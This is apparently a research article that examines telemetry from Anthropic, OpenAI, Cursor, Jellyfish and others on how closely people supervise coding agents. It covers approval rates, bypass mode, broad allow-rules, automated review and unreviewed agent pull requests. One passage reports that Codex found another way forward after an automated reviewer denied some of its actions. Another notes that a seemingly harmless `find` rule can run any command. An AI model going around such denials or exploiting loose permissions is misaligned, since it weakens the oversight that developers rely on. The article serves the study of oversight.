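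Jellyfish uses the same bands to report that long turns with low supervision add about 11,800 net lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high supervision. An agent has more time to write code when the human takes up less of the turn, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. The tasks probably differed. A person may step in often because a job is delicate and needs only a small change, or because the agent is going wrong, and Jellyfish says it cannot tell which. It still describes the low-supervision pattern as letting agents build code "without checking or corroborating", but its telemetry cannot establish this because it does not record silent reading.

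Reporting the human's active minutes alongside the length of each turn would remove the arithmetic problem. If people were active for two minutes in both a typical ten-minute turn and a typical 90-minute one, they would be spending no more time supervising the longer job. If they were instead active for 18 minutes in the longer turn, they would be supervising both at the same rate. Jellyfish's bands put all of these turns in the same category.

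## Background runs, parallel agents and the size of delegated tasks

Turn length describes one agent at a time. If a developer runs three agents at once on separate jobs for an hour each, the log shows three one-hour turns, just as it would if they had run on three different days. OpenAI's researchers have therefore added up how long all of a user's agents run in a day, counted how many run at once, and estimated how much work people ask for.

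By these measures, OpenAI staff often run several agents in parallel, while most outside users still run one at a time. But outside users have begun to request much bigger tasks.

### Adding up runtime across agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex. The authors are OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid as contractors. Their measure of daily runtime is the total time that a user's agents were active, under four rules:

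- Overlapping turns count in full. Two agents working through the same hour add two hours, so a user's total can exceed 24 hours in a day.
- Gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses count as runtime. The researchers remove longer gaps, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for the user.
- A turn belongs to the day on which it began.
- Scripted runs do not count, and users who were inactive on a given day do not enter that day's figures.

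The 30-minute rule removes some of the waiting time that inflates turn lengths. A permission prompt left unanswered for 40 minutes adds nothing to the total, but one left for 25 minutes still adds 25. The rule may also remove real work, because a 45-minute test run with no response from the agent looks the same as a long pause. Leaving out scripted runs also omits some unattended work, as it does in Anthropic's figure of ten actions per prompt.

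Daily runtime shows how much agents work for someone, which is different from how long they work alone. In this invented example, three developers have the same total:

| Work in one day | Longest turn | Most agents at once | Daily runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent works for three hours | 3 hours | 1 | 3 hours |
| Three agents work through the same hour | 1 hour | 3 | 3 hours |
| One agent handles 36 prompts, at five minutes each | 5 minutes | 1 | 3 hours |

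The developer in the last row returned to the agent every five minutes.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of runtime. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours on an average day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock or seven running through a ten-hour working day. The 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April.

Johnston and colleagues report that daily runtime at OpenAI grew proportionally faster among users at lower percentiles than among the heaviest users, though the heaviest users gained the most hours. By contrast, Anthropic's median turn length stayed flat and only the longest turns grew. The two findings are compatible because daily runtime also rises when people send more prompts or start more agents, even if turns don't get longer.

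Some of the growth may also come from work that moved from one product to another. The figures cover all of OpenAI's staff, and its legal, finance and recruiting teams switched to majority Codex use around April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. A lawyer who used to draft memos in ChatGPT and now drafts them in Codex adds to Codex runtime without necessarily delegating more.

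Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile of daily runtime rose by roughly 25% among users on business plans and 50% among those on personal plans. The median outside user still ran agents only intermittently. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's employees are a poor guide to other workplaces, because those employees have no usage limits and share advice on using the tools.

### How many agents run at once

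Johnston and colleagues also measured each user's peak concurrency, the largest number of agents running at once, during the week before 11 June 2026. Two agents counted as concurrent if their turns were in different threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

| Codex users | Never ran two agents at once | Growth in 99th percentile of daily runtime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 10.7% | nearly 88% |
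| Business plans | 67.4% | about 25% |
| Personal plans | 63.9% | about 50% |

Nearly 28.6% of OpenAI's employees had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Most outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once.

A weekly peak tends to overstate how much people work in parallel. Someone who asks a quick question in a second thread while another agent finishes a job counts as running two agents, even if the overlap happened once and lasted 30 seconds. About a third of outside users ran agents in parallel at least once, so the share who do it regularly must be smaller.

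Jellyfish reports that 84% of active users among its customers peak at one or two agents, which supports the finding that most people run very few. The Codex figures imply almost the same proportion. If 67.4% of business users never ran agents in parallel and more than half of the rest never ran more than two at once, at least 83.7% peaked at one or two.

Jellyfish also found that people who launch four or more agents spend over 80% of their session time attending to a single one. It concludes that human attention limits how many agents people can use. Cost and a shortage of tasks that can run in parallel could also limit the number. But if attention is the main limit, people must still be following much of what their agents do, which would be evidence against the idea that they start agents and leave them unattended.

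Cursor's figures show that its most engaged users are much more likely than those in the middle to run agents in parallel. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* compares the most engaged users with those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement over 28 days. In the most engaged group, 86.6% opened a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% in the middle group. The proportions who did so with at least two others already running were 40.4% and 3.1%.

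Part of this gap may come from how Cursor groups its users. In a similar chart on feature use, Cursor sorts people by how many tokens they consume. If it did the same here, people who run several agents at once would tend to land in the top group because parallel agents consume more tokens. The same problem affects Cursor's finding that 81% of its power users used subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of the median group.

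Cursor's 25.2% is also hard to compare with the third of outside Codex users who ran agents in parallel. Cursor's window is four times as long, which gives people more chances to run agents in parallel at least once. If a user had a 10% chance of doing so in any given week, independently of other weeks, the chance of doing so at least once in four weeks would be 34%.

### The size of requested tasks

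A developer can delegate more by asking for more in one message, without running agents for longer or running more of them. To measure the size of these requests, Johnston and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, estimate from Codex conversations how many minutes an experienced person would need to do the requested work without AI. They instructed it to count only hands-on work and to ignore waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's running time.

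In December 2025, 2.1% of users on personal plans sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These figures are proportions of users, not requests. Someone who sends 500 small requests and one very large one counts the same as someone who sends only large ones. People who use Codex more often are therefore more likely to cross the threshold during the month, even if their typical request is no bigger.

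A rough calculation suggests that heavier use cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose every user sends the same number of requests and each request has the same small chance of being an eight-hour one. The growth in requests needed to move the proportion from 2.1% to 25.6%, with no change in that chance, is:

ln(1 − 0.256) ÷ ln(1 − 0.021) ≈ 14

If the mix of requests had stayed the same, users would have had to send 14 times as many requests in May as in December to account for the rise in eight-hour requests, but only 2.8 times as many to account for the rise in one-hour requests. With 2.8 times as many requests, the eight-hour proportion would have reached about 6%. Users differ greatly in how much they use Codex, so the exact numbers mean little, but very large requests probably did become more common relative to large ones.

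The estimates come from a 0.1% random sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. The sample excludes business customers, and people who work on confidential code may be less likely to opt in. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about professional teams, which may delegate larger or smaller tasks.

The model's time estimates are better for ranking tasks than for predicting how long they take. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. But self-contained contest problems are very different from a day's work in an existing codebase, so the test does not show that a task estimated at eight hours would take a person eight hours.

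The model generally predicted longer times than the fastest solvers needed, partly because those solvers were unusually skilled, according to the researchers. If its estimates for ordinary work are also double the true time, the "eight-hour" tasks really take four hours. A consistent error of this kind would make the figures for both months misleading, but would not by itself produce a rise.

The estimated size of a request also doesn't show how long the agent runs or whether it succeeds. An agent might finish a task that would take a person eight hours in 20 minutes, or work on it for three hours and fail, and the estimate would be the same. Users often keep steering the agent after their largest requests. In May 2026, the first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Users tend to start with the broadest request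 and follow it with narrower refinements.

### Completed tasks in OpenAI's research organization

OpenAI has also published figures on whether agents succeed at large tasks and whether people have to help, but only for its own research organization. It published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. In the September report, "researcher" means any member of the organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

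In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the August ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent runtime per human workday, often from several agents running at once. The ratio measures runtime rather than the amount of research done, so three agents that each spent eight hours retrying a broken build would also add three agent-workdays.

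According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November report put average runtime at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents. The increase from 3.1 in August to 5.7 suggests fast growth, but the August figure is a ratio to human labor and the later one is an average per researcher, so their denominators may differ.

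An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 hours, about 18 times the 2.5 hours recorded for the median OpenAI employee in June. The ratio doesn't measure growth over the four months, because the June figure is a median across all kinds of staff and the later one is an average among researchers.

The September report also sorts tasks by how long they would take a human, as an estimate, and uses an automated classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. These tasks come from a company whose staff use agents unusually heavily.

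Agents completed more tasks without help by the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from the November report:

| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | Completed without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This measures unattended work more closely than runtime or requested size does, because a task counts only if the agent succeeded and nobody intervened. However, OpenAI updated its method for the comparison, so the table is not a direct continuation of the September series. The hours are again human hours, not running time.

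OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varies widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the total, overall success would rise from 30% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

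Learning which jobs suit an agent still changes how people work, and it could reduce how often they need to step in. But it would not mean that agents had improved at any particular job, or that researchers had become more willing to let them do difficult jobs unattended.

The 25% success rate on complex inference coding tasks counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it, though the standfirst of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes them all as failures.

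According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task can count towards the 26% even if a person watched throughout, whereas OpenAI's estimate excludes any task in which a person intervened.

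### Pull requests from agents

Background agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. Jellyfish tracks the share of each company's pull requests that come from autonomous agents. At the 90th percentile of companies, this share was roughly 2% in April 2025, 10% in January 2026, 14.5% at the end of February and 35% by April. At the median company, it stayed near 2%.

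In its August 2026 edition, Jellyfish put the figure at 48% for "top adopters", based on a dataset of 99 million pull requests and more than 1,300 companies. The increase from 35% is probably real, but Jellyfish does not specify in the August headline whether "top adopters" again means the 90th percentile. Even if it does, different companies may be at that percentile in each period.

Jellyfish counts a pull request as "opened by agents" if an agent opened it or if it contains commits made under an agent's identity. A pull request that a developer opened and mostly wrote would therefore count toward the 48% if it included one commit from an agent.

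The same method can also miss agents' work. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub projects, notes that Cursor's background agent signs its work, while edits made in the Cursor editor appear under the developer's name. Cursor began signing this work in early 2026, and Amplifying warns that its count grew because of that change rather than a sudden increase in use. It found 428,000 signed commits in the week ending 23 August 2026, which it treats as a minimum. Jellyfish's percentages could rise for the same reason if more tools start to label their commits, though by how much is unknown.

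An open pull request is also only a proposal. Jellyfish found that in the first three months of 2026, pull requests from fully agentic workflows were less likely to be merged than those written without AI, but the difference disappeared over the following three months. Jellyfish attributes this to better models and more experienced users. A merge shows only that the change was accepted, not whether a person checked it first.

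Cursor reports that in June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents, which run on remote machines, opened a pull request. Among conversations that ran to at least 12 turns, over 80% did. However, 67% of the pull requests from single-turn conversations merged, compared with 59% of those from the longest ones. Multiplying the two rates gives a merged change in about 22% of single-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longest ones.

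Conversations were therefore most likely to produce accepted code when a person kept sending messages. Some single-turn conversations were probably questions that didn't call for a code change, and people may persist longest with the jobs they most want finished. But an agent that runs in the background on a remote machine can still depend on frequent human direction, which a count of its pull requests would not show.

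## How often users let agents act without approval

A developer can send an agent frequent instructions and still let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, and that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic had reported in February that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40%.

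These percentages count different things. The table lists five measures that are easy to confuse, all for Claude Code.

| Measure | What it is a percentage of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | Sessions | About 20% to over 40%, depending on the user's experience (February 2026) |
| Bypass mode at the start | Interactive sessions | 25% (June 2026) |
| Ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | 62% (June 2026) |
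| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | 49.5% (June 2026) |
| Approved prompts | Permission prompts shown | 93% (March 2026), 97% (August 2026) |

One person can look trusting on some measures and cautious on others. For example, a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command and has since approved every other command by hand counts towards the 62%. Each manual approval also raises the approval rate, but none of the developer's sessions count towards the 25%.

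### Auto-approval by experience

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the rate of full auto-approval was roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and passed 40% by 750 sessions. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they do not show whether auto-approval across Claude Code rose over time.

The overall auto-approval rate could fall even if the relationship between experience and auto-approval stayed the same. Suppose newer users auto-approve 20% of sessions and experienced users 40%. If newer users' share of all sessions rose from 50% to 80%, the overall rate would drop from 30% to 24%. Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, could easily leave the impression that users across the whole product were approving less each month.

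The users with the most sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have auto-approved from their first week, and the group excludes people who gave up on the product early. Following the same people from their 10th session to their 750th would show how much individuals changed.

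Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust". But it points out that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted fewer prompts all along and taken a while to change the settings.

Anthropic describes full auto-approval as running "without any manual approval", which could mean that the user turned approval prompts off or that none came up during the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not ask before reading or searching files, so a user in Manual mode who only asks questions about the code may never see a prompt. If Anthropic counted every session without a manual approval, some of the 20% among newer users would be sessions like this.

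### Interruptions among experienced users

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad command before it runs. Even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

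The main alternative explanation, which Anthropic raises, is that experienced users attempt harder tasks. In its data, users interrupt more as tasks get more complex. Harder tasks could also explain the rise in auto-approval, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

There is some evidence that tasks were changing. Anthropic estimated from freelance job prices that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Everyone on the experience curve had joined since mid-September, so their later sessions fell in months when the typical task was more valuable. However, the estimates are coarse, and Anthropic did not break them down by how long people had used Claude Code.

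Longer turns would produce more interruptions even if users watched no more closely. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action. Prompts in Anthropic's novice sessions led to about five actions, and those in expert sessions to twelve. The chance of an interruption during the turn would then be:

Five actions: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Twelve actions: 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

That increase is larger than the one Anthropic observed. Adjusting for the kind of work narrows the gap to about 41%. A gap of that size would raise the rate to only 6.8%, producing roughly half of the observed increase. This is only a rough guide, because expertise in a task is different from the number of sessions a person has completed, but it shows that longer turns could account for much of the rise.

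The two curves also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. If experienced users interrupted 5% of turns in the 40% of sessions with full auto-approval, and 11.7% in the rest, the average would still be about 9%, assuming equal numbers of turns per session. Users would then be interrupting less often in the sessions where they had given up approvals. A much better test of the monitoring explanation would compare interruption rates for tasks of similar complexity, split by experience and approval setting.

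Many interruptions are for reasons other than catching mistakes. By Claude's classification, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share holds at every level of experience, new users interrupted to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

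Experienced users' extra interruptions may also replace refusals rather than add oversight. Suppose a new user sees one permission prompt per turn, refuses 7% of them and interrupts another 5% of turns. That user stops the agent in about 12% of turns, more often than an experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns. If the new user refused only 3% of prompts, the total would be 8%, and the experienced user would stop the agent more often. Anthropic did not publish refusals and interruptions together, so it is unclear whether experienced users stop the agent more often overall.

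Open-source developers in the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues interrupted Claude Code less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. The rate was stable over time. Although these developers were early adopters, they interrupted about as often as the new users in Anthropic's study. The two studies may define interruptions differently, and new contributors may have joined Baumann and colleagues' dataset throughout.

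Users in this dataset usually waited for the agent to finish before objecting. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Such pushback was about ten times as common as interrupting the agent, and its rate was similar even when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A language model classified the pushback, so the percentage is approximate, but the gap between pushback and interruptions is very large. People who let an agent run without approval may therefore still judge its work, even if they rarely interrupt it.

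### Bypass mode and saved rules

Anthropic's June figures describe how people set up Claude Code before automated review became the default. The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode could come from far fewer than 25% of users. For example, if 10% of users started every session that way, no one else did, and each of them ran three times as many sessions as each other user, they would account for 25% of all sessions.

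According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users can start a session in bypass mode or make it the default in their own settings, but a project's settings file cannot turn it on for them. The 25% therefore reflects choices by users or their employers, though some of those choices may have been made months earlier.

The 25% is not a fall from the 40% that Anthropic reported in February, because bypass mode is only one way to run a session without manual approval and the earlier figure applies to very experienced users.

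The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless test command and people who use bypass mode every day, and Anthropic does not separate the two groups.

Allow-rules range from narrow to very broad. A rule for one test command lets the agent run the tests. A rule for any command that starts with "python" permits almost anything, because the agent can run any Python program, including one it has just written. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" have broad rules for programs such as Python or Node, which runs JavaScript.

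It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of the 49.5% with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, 48% have a very broad rule, which is almost everyone who has a rule. If they are percentages of those with a rule, only about 24% of active users have a very broad one.

Anthropic then states that "that share" is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but does not make clear which share it means. It could be the 49.5% with any allow-rule, the 43% with broad rules for particular programs, or the two broad groups combined. The 49.5% seems the most natural reading because it is the subject of the sentence.

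Even on that reading, the growth could happen without users becoming more willing to write rules. A rule stays in place until someone deletes it, so the proportion of users with one tends to rise over time. Suppose a fixed group starts with no rules, and each week a constant 2% of those without one write their first. After 34 weeks, about half the group has a rule, and the proportion is rising by about one percentage point a week, which matches Anthropic's growth rate.

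### Settings files on public GitHub

UpGuard (2026), an outside security company, collected 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Each file lists the allow-rules for one project, meaning the commands that Claude Code may run there without asking.

| Allowed without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Stage changes for a commit (`git add`) | 32.6% |
| Search for files (`find`) | 29.0% |
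| Delete files (`rm`) | 22.2% |
| Transfer data over the web (`curl`) | 21.3% |
| Upload commits (`git push`) | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node | 14.4% |
| Open a new command shell (`bash`) | 2.6% |

Very broad rules were fairly common, though less so than Anthropic's figures might suggest. At most 31.5% of files had any of the last three rules, and that assumes no file had more than one. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because UpGuard counted files and Anthropic counted users. A developer with five projects may have five files and a broad rule in only one. UpGuard also published in January, five months before the date of Anthropic's figures.

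The proportion of files with a broad rule depends on which rules count as broad. UpGuard points out that the seemingly harmless `find` command has an option that can run any other command. Counting rules that allow `find` as broad would put the proportion at 29% or more.

The files only partly support UpGuard's conclusion that many developers put convenience ahead of long-term security. Claude Code proposes rules when a user keeps approving similar actions, and UpGuard notes that these proposals can be broad, so some users may have accepted rules they would not have written themselves. A rule that allows the agent to delete files also doesn't show that it deleted any. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbids something, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because Claude Code normally asks for approval before running shell commands that no rule covers.

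Developers who publish these files may differ from those who don't. The files are meant to stay on the developer's own machine, and UpGuard presumes that people shared them because they contained no passwords or keys. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, from another security company, Lakera, suggests that some people publish them by accident. Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found 428 with such a file, 33 of which contained credentials. If people who overlook a settings file are also careless about permissions, public files will overstate how common broad rules are.

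### The rise from 93% to 97%

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97%. Refusals therefore fell by more than half, from 7% to 3% of prompts. Anthropic gave no sample size or measurement period for either figure, so it is hard to know how much of the change is real.

Even a real rise need not mean that users trust the agent more. The rate covers only the prompts that users see, and allow-rules, bypass mode and automated review all change which prompts those are. In this invented example, users approve 98% of routine commands and 73% of unusual ones throughout:

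| Situation | Routine prompts | Unusual prompts | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see every prompt | 800 | 200 | 93% |
| Allow-rules remove 600 routine prompts | 200 | 200 | 85.5% |
| Automated review takes over 160 unusual prompts | 800 | 40 | 97% |

The approval rate both rises and falls across the three rows, even though users would make the same decision about any given command in each. Allow-rules for routine commands should lower the rate, so they probably don't explain the rise on their own. The rate would rise if people with unusual or risky work switched to other modes, leaving mostly simple jobs in Manual mode, or if newer models proposed fewer commands that users didn't want.

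Approving prompts frequently can become a habit, and Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading. As evidence, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But careful users could also produce this gap, because a plan contains many choices they might want to revise, whereas a request to run the tests rarely gives them a reason to refuse.

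### Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Approval rates are hard to compare across products because users approve different things in each. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues these differences. For example, Devin, Cognition's agent, prompts users to approve a plan and later a pull request. An approval rate for Devin would be more comparable to the 61% of plans that Claude Code users accept than to the 97% of individual prompts they accept.

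OpenAI has published the proportion of all actions that would have required a prompt, which Anthropic's approval rates do not include. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have stopped for a person's approval in manual mode. With automated review, a second agent approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three.

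The number of actions that reached a person fell from 720 to three. The researchers call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the task and settings. The 99% approval rate also comes from a model reviewer, so it cannot be compared with the 97% rate for people using Claude Code. If people had answered all 720 prompts and approved 97%, they would have refused about 22.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users have allow-rules that let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. They also report that most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens, runs under automated review. Counting tokens gives long jobs more weight, so the share of sessions or people could be much lower.

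*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode have at least one interruption. Cursor counts an interruption when the software stops to involve the user, while Anthropic counts one when the user stops the agent, so Cursor's 7% and Anthropic's 9% measure different things.

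The number of people using a mode can also reflect how the software presents it. According to a reply in a Cursor forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, one user's setting kept changing to automated review because the approval prompt for commands included a pre-ticked option to enable it. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking the option switched modes, so a count of users in automated review would include people who had meant to approve a single command.

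GitHub Copilot users can choose between default approvals, a bypass setting and Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete. GitHub (2026) announced these options without usage figures. In one reviewer's trial of the default setting, reported in Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, partly because it asked again each time it checked a word count.

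With that many prompts, even a high approval rate can still mean regular refusals. If a user had a 97% chance of approving each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be 24% in a task with nine prompts and 33% in a task with 13.

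## Code accepted without a separate human check

A permission prompt comes before an action runs, while a check on the code comes afterwards, when a person looks at what the agent wrote. People have up to four chances to make that check before the code goes into use:

- Accepting the edit: Cursor's editor can highlight an agent's changes as a diff, a display of the old and new code, and the developer keeps or undoes them.
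- Committing the code: the developer saves a set of changes to the project's history and can read through them first.
- Reviewing the pull request: a colleague, or the developer, reads the change before merging it.
- Releasing the software: the team tests or inspects the new version before users receive it.

Cursor has published a trend for edit acceptance, and researchers have measured pull request review in public repositories.

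### Cursor's jump in February

According to Cursor's *Developer Habits Report: Spring 2026*, the share of agent-made changes committed without a separate manual acceptance step rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% on 16 May.

| Period in 2026 | Share at start and end | Rise per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 6 February | 7% to 13.5% | 1.3 points |
| 6 to 24 February | 13.5% to 31.3% | 6.9 points |
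| 24 February to 16 May | 31.3% to 36.3% | 0.4 points |

About 61% of the rise happened over 18 days in February, and the share was nearly flat from mid-March. Millions of separate decisions rarely shift that abruptly and then stop, so the timing suggests a change in the software.

Cursor did change the acceptance step that month. Its editor writes an agent's edits into the file before anyone accepts them, so a developer can commit changes that are still pending. A setting called Auto-Accept on Commit determined whether the commit also counted as acceptance. According to the version 2.5 release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, Cursor removed this setting, and committing now always accepts pending changes. A user's bug report, *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* (2026), dates the release to 17 February. Cursor's staff confirmed that the removal was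 intentional when another user asked for the setting back in *"Auto Accept on commit" setting removed / cannot be disabled*.

Cursor also seems to have fixed the feature a few days earlier. In *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work*, a user with the setting on reported that a build from 3 February still made them accept edits by hand after committing, but that a build from 12 February worked.

A bug may have added to the jump. Cursor accepted some edits without showing the developer a highlighted diff or a choice. *Inline diff no longer works properly latest nightly* describes the missing diffs in a test build from 11 February, and many users complained after the release on 17 February. Cursor announced a fix shortly after its build of 24 February, according to a later page of *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes*. The share did not fall back afterwards, so the bug alone cannot explain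 the lasting rise.

The other two changes could raise the share permanently without anyone reading less code. For example, a developer might always read the agent's changes in Git before committing them. In early February, the edits might have stayed pending after the commit until the developer clicked to keep them. By late February, Cursor accepted them at the commit, without the extra click. If the measure counts that as a change without manual acceptance, as its wording suggests, the developer's share goes from 0% to 100%.

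The update probably explains much of the February jump, but it cannot explain the near-doubling between 1 January and 6 February. Some of that rise may reflect a real change in habits. Accepting edits by hand also becomes more tedious as agents make more of them, and Cursor reports that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since January. Smaller product changes could have contributed too. Cursor's staff said that version 2.4 had already fixed some cases where edits were not accepted at commit, and according to its release notes, an earlier version let agents write to Git from inside the sandbox.

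Comparing users who upgraded to version 2.5 with those who stayed on 2.4 would help separate the effect of the update from changes in users' behaviour. Quite a few people stayed on 2.4 or went back to it because forum replies recommended it as a way around the bug. They may have been unusually careful reviewers, so the best comparison would follow each group from before the update.

### A share of changes mistaken for a share of developers

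Gergely Orosz describes the same Cursor data very differently in *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. He writes that the share of developers who let agents create commits without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% "in just a month", and that these developers "no longer personally check the code".

Cursor's percentage is a share of changes, and heavy users can produce a large part of them, as with sessions in bypass mode. If 10% of developers made five times as many changes each as the rest, and only they skipped manual acceptance, about 36% of all changes would reach a commit without it. Differences of this size are realistic, since Orosz reports in the same issue that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week and a user at the 90th percentile close to 9,000.

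The full rise took four and a half months. Orosz is right that much of it happened within a month, but he links the jump to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, neither of which was available in February. Cursor users who reported the missing diffs in mid-February, in *Only some diffs are shown whhen agent makes changes*, named the older Opus 4.6. Jellyfish's run-length data for Opus 4.7 begin only in mid-March, by which time Cursor's share had almost stopped rising. The new models did not cause this jump, though they may have changed how people work in other ways.

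The data least support the claim that these developers no longer check the code. The user who reported the broken setting wanted commits to accept edits automatically because they preferred to inspect changes in Git and discard the ones they disliked there. Such a person would skip the acceptance step every time and still read the code. Others rely on that step completely, including one user in the bug threads who called it the only guarantee that someone inspects all the code during development. But accepting edits manually doesn't prove that someone read them, since one click can keep all of an agent's edits.

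Code that nobody read before the commit may still get a review in the pull request. Cursor's measure covers code only up to the commit, so it cannot show how often that happens.

### How often people review agents' pull requests

Studies of public GitHub repositories found little visible human review of agents' work in 2025. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only by AI tools, and a human visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

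These percentages cover all pull requests, including ones that never merged. A maintainer who reads all the code and merges without a comment leaves the same record as one who merges without reading it, and Duma and colleagues count both as no review.

The rate of human review also depends heavily on which projects are counted. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the dataset, a human visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to come largely from projects that record little review, rather than from people exempting agents' code from review. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on pull requests from people.

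*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests from agents. In 79.1% of them, the researchers saw no feedback that led to changes and no commits from a reviewer. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%).

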